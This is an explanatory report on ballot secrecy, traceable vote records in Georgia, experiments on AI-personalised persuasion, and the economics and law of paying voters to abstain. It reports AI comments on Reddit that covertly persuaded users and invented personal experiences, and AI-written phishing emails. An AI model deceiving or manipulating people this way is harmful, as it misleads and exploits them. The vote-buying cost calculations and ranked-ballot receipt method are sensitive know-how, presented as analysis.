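Georgians voted on 3 November using the same unpatched software and elected a new secretary of state, Penny Brown Reynolds. Glover wrote his column after the election but did not know whether the new instructions had restored secrecy in time. He urged Reynolds to begin her term with a full audit of the system.

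Ten days after the election, the coalition's director, Dufort and another voter sued Adida's organisation, VotingWorks, which helps Georgia check its results before certification. Counties send it their cast vote records for this check. According to the Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court to make VotingWorks stop accepting traceable files and secure the copies it has. VotingWorks says it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs reply that records can often still be traced without it. Both sides have a stake in the answer, but if the plaintiffs are right, Raffensperger's redaction may be weaker than Adida told the board.

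When the researchers disclosed the flaw, the same scanners were in use in parts of 21 states, and Crimmins and colleagues had found places in 11 states that appeared to have published vulnerable data. Many jurisdictions have since installed the software update, and some states don't release the records, according to Mark Lindeman of the nonpartisan group Verified Voting, quoted in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026). Georgia is the only state to use the system everywhere, and its open records law gave outsiders access to the key files. Bot Mutiny reports that every other state with Dominion software has either installed the update or doesn't release the records.

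### Public audits and secret ballots

Georgia made ballot records public so people could check the count themselves. Anyone with the cast vote records can add up the votes, compare the records with images of the paper ballots and look for errors. Dufort herself wants to do this with the November results. Redacting the record numbers probably makes such checks harder, because the numbers help match each record to its ballot.

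Kuriwaki and colleagues review the evidence that publishing detailed election results helps. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, researchers told some polling station managers that their tallies would be photographed and made public, and manipulation fell substantially at those stations. In Venezuela in 2024, the authorities declared that the president had won but withheld the polling station results, which showed that he had lost. Both examples concern totals for whole polling stations, and only 19 people in Maricopa would have had a vote revealed by such totals. There is less evidence about the added benefit of publishing every ballot, though researchers used ballot records and other data to show that a confusing ballot design in Florida was enough to swing the 2000 presidential election.

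Ballot secrecy matters because someone who can check how a person voted can pay or punish them for it. Another danger is that people may match a ballot to the wrong voter. Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Have the Right to a Secret Ballot* warns of this in opposing an Arizona proposal to publish ballots together with voters' personal information.

Many election offices compromise by hiding details of small groups. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida forbid officials to break down a precinct's results by voting method below thresholds of between five and thirty votes. Many Colorado counties blank out the choices on ballots from groups of fewer than ten, which would protect Nora if she voted in an unusual way. In Maricopa, redacting groups of five or fewer would have prevented 65% of revelations. To prevent all of them, the county would have had to redact groups of up to 31, which would also have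 affected more than 11,000 voters whose choices weren't exposed.

North Carolina instead adds noise. It raises or lowers some of its published figures by a random amount that it keeps secret, so a precinct where everyone chose the same candidate may not appear unanimous. This resembles differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person can affect a published result:

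Pr(result with the voter) ≤ e^ε × Pr(same result without the voter)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, but one voter should sometimes affect the result. If a candidate wins by a single vote, an accurate report names that candidate with probability 1 when the deciding voter is included and 0 when that voter is left out, so no value of ε can satisfy the inequality. North Carolina's election board warns that its noisy figures may show a different winner from the certified one. The state has not published its method, so researchers can't correct for the noise. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider the policy a poor fit for elections. Newer techniques could keep the official totals exact and add noise only to smaller units, but no election office uses them yet.

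Adding noise or redacting records does not hide votes from the officials who hold the original files. The secret ballot was meant partly to protect people from their own government, so the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Implications of Making Ballot Images and Cast Vote Records Public* (2023) calls withholding records on privacy grounds alone an incomplete form of ballot secrecy. Updating Georgia's scanners would stop them from producing traceable numbers, which would protect voters from officials and contractors as well as the public. It would not help someone who is the only voter in a group. Officials can protect that person only by making the groups larger, for example by merging precincts or using fewer ballot styles.

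## Does knowing a person's traits make a message more persuasive?

Knowing how someone probably votes, or that she is probably pregnant, helps a persuader only if it leads to a more persuasive message. Public worry often combines three claims that have different levels of support. There is strong evidence that AI can change people's minds, but mixed evidence that knowing facts about each person makes it much more persuasive. The third claim is that this still holds when the facts are guesses, which very few experiments have tested.

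*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion broadly, as changing someone's beliefs or opinions about a particular matter. Manipulation is influence that wrongs the person, but philosophers disagree about what the wrong is. Some think it is hiding the influence, so that the person can't correct for it. Others think it is bypassing the person's judgement, for example by exploiting a fear, whether or not the person notices.

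Suppose a campaign's model guesses from Nora's gardening posts that she is pregnant. Nearly everyone would call it manipulation if the campaign sent her a false story that its opponent will close the nearest maternity ward, but hardly anyone would if it accurately answered her question about parental leave. People disagree about cases in between, such as when the campaign sends her a true message about the ward only because of its guess and doesn't tell her why. Anyone who considers hidden influence manipulative will call this manipulation. A defender of the campaign could reply that the message gives Nora a real reason, which she can check, and that shops choose what to show customers in much the same way. Experimenters measure how far opinions move, which can't settle whether the influence was fair.

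### Adverts matched to personality

In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported on three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used Likes to identify people who were probably extraverted or introverted, or high or low in openness to new experiences, and showed them adverts designed for one type or the other. Adverts that matched the person's type got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that psychological tailoring changes what people do. But few people responded to the adverts. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, about 3.1 million people saw an advert and only 390 purchases followed, so even a 50% increase means fewer than a hundred extra sales.

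Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that users weren't randomly assigned to the adverts. Facebook's system learns which users respond to an advert and then shows it to more people like them. The extraverts who saw the "extraverted" advert may therefore have differed in age or shopping habits from the extraverts who saw the other one, and that alone could have changed the number of clicks. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but without random assignment, nobody can be sure how much of the gain came from matching the adverts to users' personalities.

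Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by assigning political adverts at random in surveys. They first tested which adverts worked best on which kinds of people, then had a program choose one for each new participant. In one study, this targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than simpler strategies, but the gain appeared mainly on one of two issues. Matching adverts to several facts about a person worked no better than matching them to one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, called this the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting to that point.

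### Tailored messages written by AI

A campaign has to write and test many adverts before it can match them to people in this way. A language model can write a new one for each person in seconds, so Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4 could tailor messages by itself. They gave it one to nine facts that participants had reported about themselves, such as age, education, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote each of these participants a 200-word message on one of four political issues. Other participants got a message tailored to false traits, or GPT-4's best message for a general audience.

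The general message moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points compared with a control group. The message tailored to real traits moved it by 4.83 points, and the message tailored to false ones by 3.12. The gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on two of the four issues the tailored message clearly did worse. On sanctions against China, for example, it moved opinion by 7.29 points, compared with 11.94 for the general one. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person made no detectable difference.

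Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument on an issue may be the same for almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what particular groups think, or may have treated the members of a varied group, such as Democrats, as if they were all alike. For example, a retired Democrat who hunts might find a message written for "an older Democrat" slightly insulting. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as final. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

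Other experiments from this period had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political adverts worked better when they suited the reader's personality. They warned of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's personalities from what they read, then write adverts for them without human help. Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that participants preferred AI-written messages that fitted their politics. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician whose message appealed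 to liberal values rather than conservative ones.

### The debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues ran the experiment most often cited as evidence that personal data makes messages more persuasive. In it, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

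The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

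The 81.2% became famous, but it compares an AI that had personal data with a human who had none, so it mixes two differences. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain from personalisation, which is a mistake. What the data added to GPT-4 is the ratio of the two GPT-4 results:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

That is an increase of about 49% in the odds. The original paper reported that this gain was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* published in September 2026. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The results are therefore compatible with no gain and with more than a doubling of the odds. The best estimate is still that personal data helps, but there were too few debates to be confident.

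The human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same facts. But they had only minutes to read a stranger's details and think of a suitable argument, so a skilled canvasser might still benefit from such facts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger trials have since measured the gain more precisely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model given the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" moved them by an average of 8.34 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much various changes added.

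| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalising | 0.43 |

The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The others also used nine facts such as age, sex and party, either to train the model or to choose among its replies. None of these methods added more than one point in any experiment. The confidence interval for the average gain, from 0.22 to 0.64, excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, though small. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more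 persuasion, so personal information added roughly as much as one or two extra claims.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A persuader who packs a message with claims, some of them false, could therefore gain more than one who carefully studies the audience. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

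In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said whether they were likely to vote for Trump or Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate. Rand's *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science* (2025) describes the effects as larger than those of ordinary video adverts. The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence about policy, not with psychological techniques. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them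 and had agreed to talk to it, whereas most voters would ignore such a chatbot.

AI can now out-persuade experts without a detailed profile of the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had time to research the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who had opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different human groups. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

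The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests its advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly.

### Why the results differ

Microtargeting can work only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose a campaign has one message about a new railway that stresses jobs and another that stresses shorter journeys. If the jobs message moves younger voters by six points and older voters by four, while the journeys message moves them by five and three, the campaign should send everyone the jobs message, and knowing voters' ages would not help. But suppose the jobs message moves the young by six and the old by two, and the journeys message does the reverse. With equal numbers of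 each, either message alone would move opinion by an average of four points, and matching the messages to age would raise this to six. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which most political messages moved different groups in similar ways. Tappin and colleagues found a worthwhile difference on one issue but little on another, so a study's result can depend on the issue it tests.

Studies also differ in what they compare tailored messages with. Matz and colleagues compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so part of the gain they found may come from the harm an unsuitable message does. A campaign can also send everyone a strong general message, and tailoring looks much weaker compared with that.

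Tailoring can mean several things. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, separates changes in style, such as tone and length, from changes in which arguments the AI emphasises. Either might persuade people without the other. Repetition may matter too. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people gave individual messages about exercise similar ratings whether or not an AI had adapted them to their personality, but those who received more adapted messages had a different overall impression of the system. Most persuasion experiments last for a single message or conversation, so they would not detect an effect that builds up over months.

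A chatbot can also learn about people as they talk. Someone who tells it "I'd support the railway if it didn't go through my village" has revealed more about how to persuade them than their age and party would. This may be why personal data added so little in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025. It also means that a chatbot given no personal data beforehand may still tailor its arguments.

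Finally, the studies that measured the gain from personal data mostly used GPT-4 and its close successors, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model might do more with the same facts, but it would probably also write a better general message, so the gain from personal data need not grow.

### Experiments with guessed traits

In most of these experiments, participants filled in a form about themselves, but a persuader who profiles strangers has to rely on a model's guesses. The best-known field test using such guesses took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there from 34 accounts. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, the researchers tailored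 replies to users' sex, age, ethnicity and political orientation, which they had inferred from the users' earlier posts.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The Zurich team reported in a draft that AI comments written with the inferred traits won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI comments written without them and about 3% for ordinary users' comments. The difference of one percentage point between the AI comments could easily be chance, though *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) summarises the report as showing that AI was especially persuasive when personalised. Nobody asked the users whether the inferred traits were correct, so the result doesn't show whether the tailoring failed or the guesses were wrong. Some of the AI comments also invented personal experiences, including that of a rape victim, and these inventions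 may have won deltas that an honest comment would not have.

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April and complained to the university. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The team then decided not to publish. It had argued that telling people about the AI would have spoiled the test, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The need for secrecy is a real difficulty for research on covert influence, but the forum's users had agreed to have other people challenge their opinions, not to let anyone profile them or lie to them for an experiment.

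Tailoring may matter more in phishing, where a fraudster tries to make someone click a link. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 volunteers. An AI system searched for public information about each person and used it to write an email. The researchers judged the information accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same as for emails written by human experts. In a control group that received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The ordinary emails were not AI-written, so better writing may explain part of the difference. But a phishing email only needs to look as though it was meant for the recipient, not change their opinion, and a correct detail about their work helps with that.

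A model may also react to what it infers about a person during the conversation. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these readings and was told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants learned that the readings were being shared, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

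The effect was large, but the group was very small. The chatbot also got its extra instructions only when it had the readings. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it judged people's emotions correctly, so it may have been more persuasive because it tended to ask fewer questions. If larger trials confirm the result, a few minutes of live signals may help a persuader more than a list of someone's traits.

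### The cost of a wrong guess

A wrong guess can make a message worse than one that assumes nothing about the reader. Let p be the share of guesses that are right, G the gain from a message that matches the person, and L the loss from one that doesn't, both compared with a general message. The average result is:

net gain = p × G − (1 − p) × L

In an invented example, tailoring a message gains two points when the guess about a person's trait is right and loses one point when it is wrong. If 80% of the guesses are right, the average net gain is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points. At 60%, it falls to 0.8 points. Tailoring gives a net gain as long as more than a third of the guesses are right.

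If a mismatch subtracts three points instead of one, the net gain is 1.0 point at 80% accuracy and zero at 60%. GPT-4o correctly inferred a Reddit user's party from a single text about 62% of the time, which would yield a gain of only 0.1 points. Tailoring messages only when the model's confidence is high would raise the average gain, but it would leave out many of the independents and weak partisans a campaign most wants to win.

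Real experiments give some idea of the true values. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six posts that appeared to come from cancer charities. Some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a person with the opposite traits, and some were general. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. The table shows results from the second of their two experiments, with 642 participants, alongside those of Hackenburg and Margetts.

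| Measure | General message | Matches the person | Suits someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points (Hackenburg and Margetts) | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Share of the bonus given to each post, % (Caffier and colleagues) | 11.1 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Rating of AI-written posts, from 1 to 7 (Caffier and colleagues) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |

Judging by the donation figures, matching posts to people's traits is worthwhile even if the traits are guessed with almost any accuracy, because a mismatch barely reduced donations. Judging by the ratings, guessing could only make the posts worse, since matching didn't help and mismatching did harm. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matching didn't increase donations compared with general posts, while mismatching reduced them. Ten cents is also very little money, and people may think more carefully about a real donation.

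The mismatches in these tests were severe: a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might get a post written for an older, right-wing, religious man. A model that profiles her will probably get only one or two of these traits wrong, so the average loss in persuasiveness may be smaller in practice. But some single mistakes are worse than any in the experiments. If a campaign congratulates Nora on her pregnancy when she has just had a miscarriage, it will probably lose her vote and perhaps those of the friends she tells.

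Tailoring also costs money. Du and colleagues paid $0.59 to profile one Twitter account, so profiling a million voters would cost about $590,000, not including the cost of matching accounts to names. If the voters then talked with a chatbot, tailoring its messages might add about 0.43 points, the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, and less if many of the guesses were wrong. Telling the chatbot to use more facts and evidence added 2.29 points and costs almost nothing.

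### What campaigns did in 2026

*You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports on a Harvard event in September 2026 where strategists from both parties said that campaigns' use of data had changed little since Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. They expected AI to change it from 2028. Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, predicted that a campaign would eventually press a button and send 20 million voters "20 million different campaigns", though probably not in 2028.

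Campaigns did use AI for other work. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that they were using more AI-generated content and often didn't disclose it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Their own results suggest that such conversations could be effective even if the AI knows nothing about the person beforehand.

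Some campaigns are interested in testing messages on simulated voters before sending them to real ones. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026) that language models imitate average behaviour well but unusual people poorly. Novelli would allow simulated groups for low-risk work such as internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether a party should enter an alliance. A campaign that relied on simulated voters could end up tailoring its messages to stereotypes, as Hackenburg and Margetts suspect GPT-4 did.

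None of these accounts describes a campaign that used AI to infer voters' private traits from their posts and then tailored a message to each voter based on those traits. A campaign that did this would have little reason to announce it, and unless the law required disclosure, each voter would see only one ordinary-looking message.

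## Does it make bribery, coercion and punishment easier?

Someone who can't change Nora's mind might try to pay or threaten her instead. A briber needs to know whom to approach, how much to offer and, afterwards, whether the person kept the bargain. Inference can help a briber avoid wasting money on people who already agree. It may also help set the price, since court files and posts can reveal debts or a lost job. But it can't show whether Nora kept the bargain. If a model gives her a 90% chance of voting Democratic before she takes the money, it will probably give her the same chance afterwards, because a secret vote leaves no trace in the data it uses. A briber who wants proof needs evidence from the ballots themselves. Georgia's records were unusual in providing such evidence.

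### Paying opponents to stay at home

Abstention is easier to check, because American voter files show who voted. *Big Data Analytics and How to Buy an Election* (Sønderholm, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2021) argues that a rich person could therefore buy an election lawfully by paying opponents not to vote. Political scientists call this negative vote buying. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying*, direct vote buying fell sharply when New York adopted the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century, but candidates' supporters began paying suspected opponents to abstain.

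In an example by Sønderholm and fellow philosophers, a buyer asks a data company to predict how each of 1,000 voters will vote. The buyer then offers the likely opponents paid work on election day, collecting litter outside their home county for as long as the polls are open. The contract doesn't mention voting. People who don't sign get a higher offer, up to a limit, and after the election the buyer checks the voter file to see who didn't vote. The philosophers don't endorse the plan, and they suggest rules that would prevent it.

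They think paying people not to vote could work in a close race. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, so 538 abstentions among his voters would have changed the result. But nobody knew beforehand that the margin would be so small, so a cautious buyer would have paid for many more.

The plan also assumes that an algorithm can predict each person's price. Sønderholm and colleagues give no evidence for this, and the rising offers would make prediction harder, because voters who hear that refusing brings a better offer have a reason to keep refusing.

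### Is the contract legal?

Federal law seems to forbid paying people not to vote. The U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023) makes it a crime to pay anyone "either to vote or withhold his vote", or to accept such a payment. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or up to two if the violation was wilful. Another federal law sets a penalty of up to five years for paying people to register or vote, but it does not mention abstention.

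Sønderholm and colleagues reply that the buyer is paying for litter collection, and that not voting is only a consequence. They compare the contract with one signed by Susan, an imaginary chef who takes a job on an oil rig four days before an election, too late to vote early. She can't vote either, yet no court would cancel her contract. They also point out that anyone may hold a festival with free food at a polling place in an area that favours their party, knowing it will raise turnout there.

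Both comparisons leave out the purpose of the payment. The oil company wants a chef and doesn't care how Susan votes, whereas the buyer hires only likely opponents. Sønderholm and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer would probably not object if these people stayed at home and collected no litter, provided they didn't vote. The festival is open to everyone, including people who don't vote, and its organisers can't demand proof of voting, but the buyer offers the contract only to selected people and checks the voter file afterwards.

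A jury can look past the wording of such an agreement. The US Department of Justice's 2017 handbook on election crimes cites a case in which an appeals court upheld a vote-buying conviction because the jurors were entitled to infer that the payments were for voting, not for campaign work. The buyer's list of targets, rising offers and checks of the voter file would be evidence of the same kind. No court appears to have ruled on a contract like this one, but the claim that it is lawful is the weakest part of the argument.

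If the contract is illegal, it also gives people much less reason to stay away from the polls. Sønderholm and colleagues expect signers to stay away partly because they fear a lawsuit. But American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal bargains, and the buyer would have to describe the arrangement in public to sue.

### What a better guess is worth

Suppose that a payment W makes someone abstain who would otherwise have voted with probability t. If that person votes, the chance of a vote for the buyer's opponent is p, and the chance of a vote for the buyer's own candidate is 1 − p. Each payment therefore removes an average of tp votes from the opponent and t(1 − p) from the buyer's side. The difference is t(2p − 1), so the cost of improving the margin by one vote is:

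cost per net vote = W / (t(2p − 1))

The table uses a payment of $200 and a 70% chance of voting. The last two columns apply the formula to Florida's 538 votes.

| Chance that the person supports the opponent (p) | Cost per net vote | Payments needed for 538 net votes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $1,430 | 3,843 | $769,000 |
| 0.80 | $480 | 1,281 | $256,000 |
| 0.95 | $320 | 854 | $171,000 |

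If the buyer's guesses are right only half the time (p = 0.5), the buyer removes equal numbers of votes from both sides and gains nothing. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about $950 per net vote, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 saves about another $160. GPT-4o guessed Reddit users' parties correctly 62% of the time from a single text and about 80% of the time from the best combination of texts, which covers much of the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

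In many states, however, including Florida, the voter file lists each person's party, so a buyer doesn't need a model to infer it. If 92% of a party's registered voters support its candidate, the buyer pays about $340 per net vote without a model. If a model could choose a group in which 95% support the candidate, it would save the buyer just over $20 per net vote. Inference is worth more to the buyer where the file lists no party.

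Legal methods can also be much cheaper. Sønderholm and colleagues cite an estimate that election festivals bring out extra voters for $48 each. If 80% of the extra voters in a precinct support the organiser's candidate, the festival costs $80 per net vote, a sixth of what the bribe costs at the same accuracy. A rich supporter therefore has little reason to risk prison by bribing voters.

### People who vote anyway, and people who talk

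The calculation assumes that everyone who takes the money would otherwise have had a 70% chance of voting. But the people most willing to take it are probably those who were unlikely to vote anyway. If their chance of voting was only 30%, the cost at p = 0.8 rises from about $480 to $1,110. If half of those who would have voted do so despite the payment, the cost doubles to about $2,220.

They have several ways to do so. The contract doesn't stop anyone from voting early, as slightly more than 40% of American voters did in 2016 and a larger share did in both presidential elections since. Colorado mails a ballot to every active registered voter, so Nora could vote at home and still spend election day collecting litter in the next county. If an election has 600 opponents and 400 supporters, and all the supporters vote, the buyer can't win once 401 opponents have voted early, even by paying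 all the other opponents.

Workers may also have a right to leave work to vote. In 2020, 19 states gave them no such right, and Sønderholm and colleagues suggest that a buyer could concentrate on those states. Elsewhere, a worker could take the money and still vote during the day without breaking the contract. The buyer could learn this from the voter file only after the election, too late to change the result.

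The buyer also has to keep thousands of strangers quiet. If one person in ten accepts, 1,281 payments require about 12,800 offers. Even if each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist or the police, somebody almost certainly will. On 4 November 2024 an Instagram post showed a text message that seemed to offer $200 for a vote for Kamala Harris. *No, this advocacy group isn't paying people $200 to vote* (Swann, 2024) had found the claim false by the next day.

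Public turnout records can be used to pressure individual voters by name. In late October 2024, two groups that promote turnout sent Maryland voters a "Voter Report Card" showing their own voting records and those of unnamed neighbours, and said they would check after the election whether the recipient had voted. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Cease and Desist* (2024), people who complained felt threatened, and one wondered whether to vote again. On 31 October, two days after the mailing arrived, the attorney general ordered the groups to stop, saying they had broken state and federal law.

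### Vote buying where the ballot is secret

Vote buying nevertheless survives in many countries with secret ballots. Sønderholm and colleagues cite a count that found vote buying in 52.2% of elections in Asia and 65.5% in post-Soviet countries between 2012 and 2016. The Global Anticorruption Blog gives several reasons. In a village with a few dozen voters, the totals reveal a lot about who voted how. Party workers see which neighbours attend rallies or take the party's bus to the polls. Many people also feel obliged to return a favour. One party worker in Argentina judged how neighbours had voted by whether they could look him in the eye afterwards.

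A language model could replace some of this local knowledge, such as which households support which party. It can't as easily replace the sense of obligation to a neighbour, which helps a bribe work without proof of how someone voted. A stranger who sends money to a list of names would probably get less in return than a neighbour would.

A bribe can also work by making voters doubt that their ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election. Some read that a party's agent had offered them goods, while others read that the agent had not. Of those who imagined an offer, 16.3% thought it very likely that the agent could find out how they voted, compared with 11.8% of the others.

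The effect was much larger in a laboratory game with 70 students. A candidate could offer a voter money, and had a 40% chance of being able to see the voter's choice and punish it. Only the candidate knew whether they had this power. Of 60 students asked later, 83% believed that a candidate who made an offer could see the vote, but only 10% believed this of a candidate who made no offer. An offer raised the estimated chance of a vote for that candidate from 6% to 63%. The students' suspicion was reasonable because they knew that some candidates could see their votes, but voters with a well-run secret ballot have less reason to suspect this.

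Private information might make the bluff more convincing. If a message to Nora mentioned her street, her sabbath and her morning sickness, she might suspect that the sender could also find out her vote. Ascencio and Chang didn't test this. In their theory, an offer is convincing because candidates who can't see the vote don't usually make one. If AI let anyone send thousands of such messages, an offer would no longer be good evidence that the sender could see the vote, at least to voters who knew how easy they were to produce.

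### When a ranking becomes a receipt

Some voting systems let a voter prove how they voted. In instant-runoff voting, people rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass those votes to each voter's next choice. With ten candidates there are 3,628,800 possible complete rankings, far more than the number of voters in most places. Someone buying votes could therefore ask a voter to put a certain candidate first and the rest in an unusual order. If the published results contain that order, the voter probably voted as agreed.

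Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, worked out when this is possible. If there are S possible rankings, all equally likely, and m people vote, the expected number of rankings that nobody uses is:

S × (1 − 1/S)ᵐ

In Oakland's 2022 election for mayor, about 125,000 people voted and could rank five of the ten candidates. This allowed 63,590 possible rankings, including those with gaps, of which about 8,906 (14%) would go unused. A buyer who wanted 1,500 votes they could check would have had to buy about 10,710, because most of the assigned rankings would also have appeared on other people's ballots. If voters could have ranked all ten candidates, they would have had about 235 million possible rankings, and the buyer would have needed only 1,501 votes. The example is hypothetical because Oakland publishes less detail than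 the method requires.

Real voters favour some rankings over others, so even more rankings go unused. When Williams and colleagues simulated the scheme with data from San Francisco's 2019 election for mayor, more than 95% of randomly chosen rankings matched no real vote. Most ranked elections are safer because they have fewer candidates. In half of the 36 elections the researchers examined, voters were expected to use about 98% or more of the possible rankings.

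They found no evidence that anyone has bought votes this way. Officials can prevent it by letting people rank fewer candidates or by publishing less detail, such as leaving out which positions a voter skipped. The method needs no AI. But if an election office doesn't fix the weakness, a buyer could use inference to choose whom to pay, then use the weakness to check that they complied.

### Payments based on voter data

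In October 2024 the company behind the party game Cards Against Humanity offered up to $100 to Americans who had not voted in 2020 if they wrote an apology, made a plan to vote and posted a ready-made insult about Donald Trump. CBS News' *Cards Against Humanity offers to pay nonvoters to go to the polls* (2024) reports that the company collected people's personal details through a website and checked them against voter data it had bought from a broker. The company said the data had been easy to get.

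The offer was largest in seven battleground states, and NBC DFW (2024) describes its targets as "blue-leaning" (inclined towards the Democrats). The company thus used personal data to decide whom to pay and location to decide how much. To be paid, people had to make the apology, the plan and the post, but they didn't have to prove that they voted. By the time of the CBS News report, 1,767 people had apologised, so the payments would have totalled at most about $177,000. The reports don't mention AI, and the company advertised the offer openly, which a briber could not do.

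Elon Musk's political group, America PAC, also paid people through contracts that did not mention buying votes. It offered $1 million a day to voters in swing states who signed a petition. Its lawyer told a Philadelphia court that the group had hired the recipients as spokespeople, not chosen them by chance, according to Fortune (2024). Courthouse News reports that the group's director testified that he had "used the petition like a job application", checked that people were registered to vote and looked at their social media.

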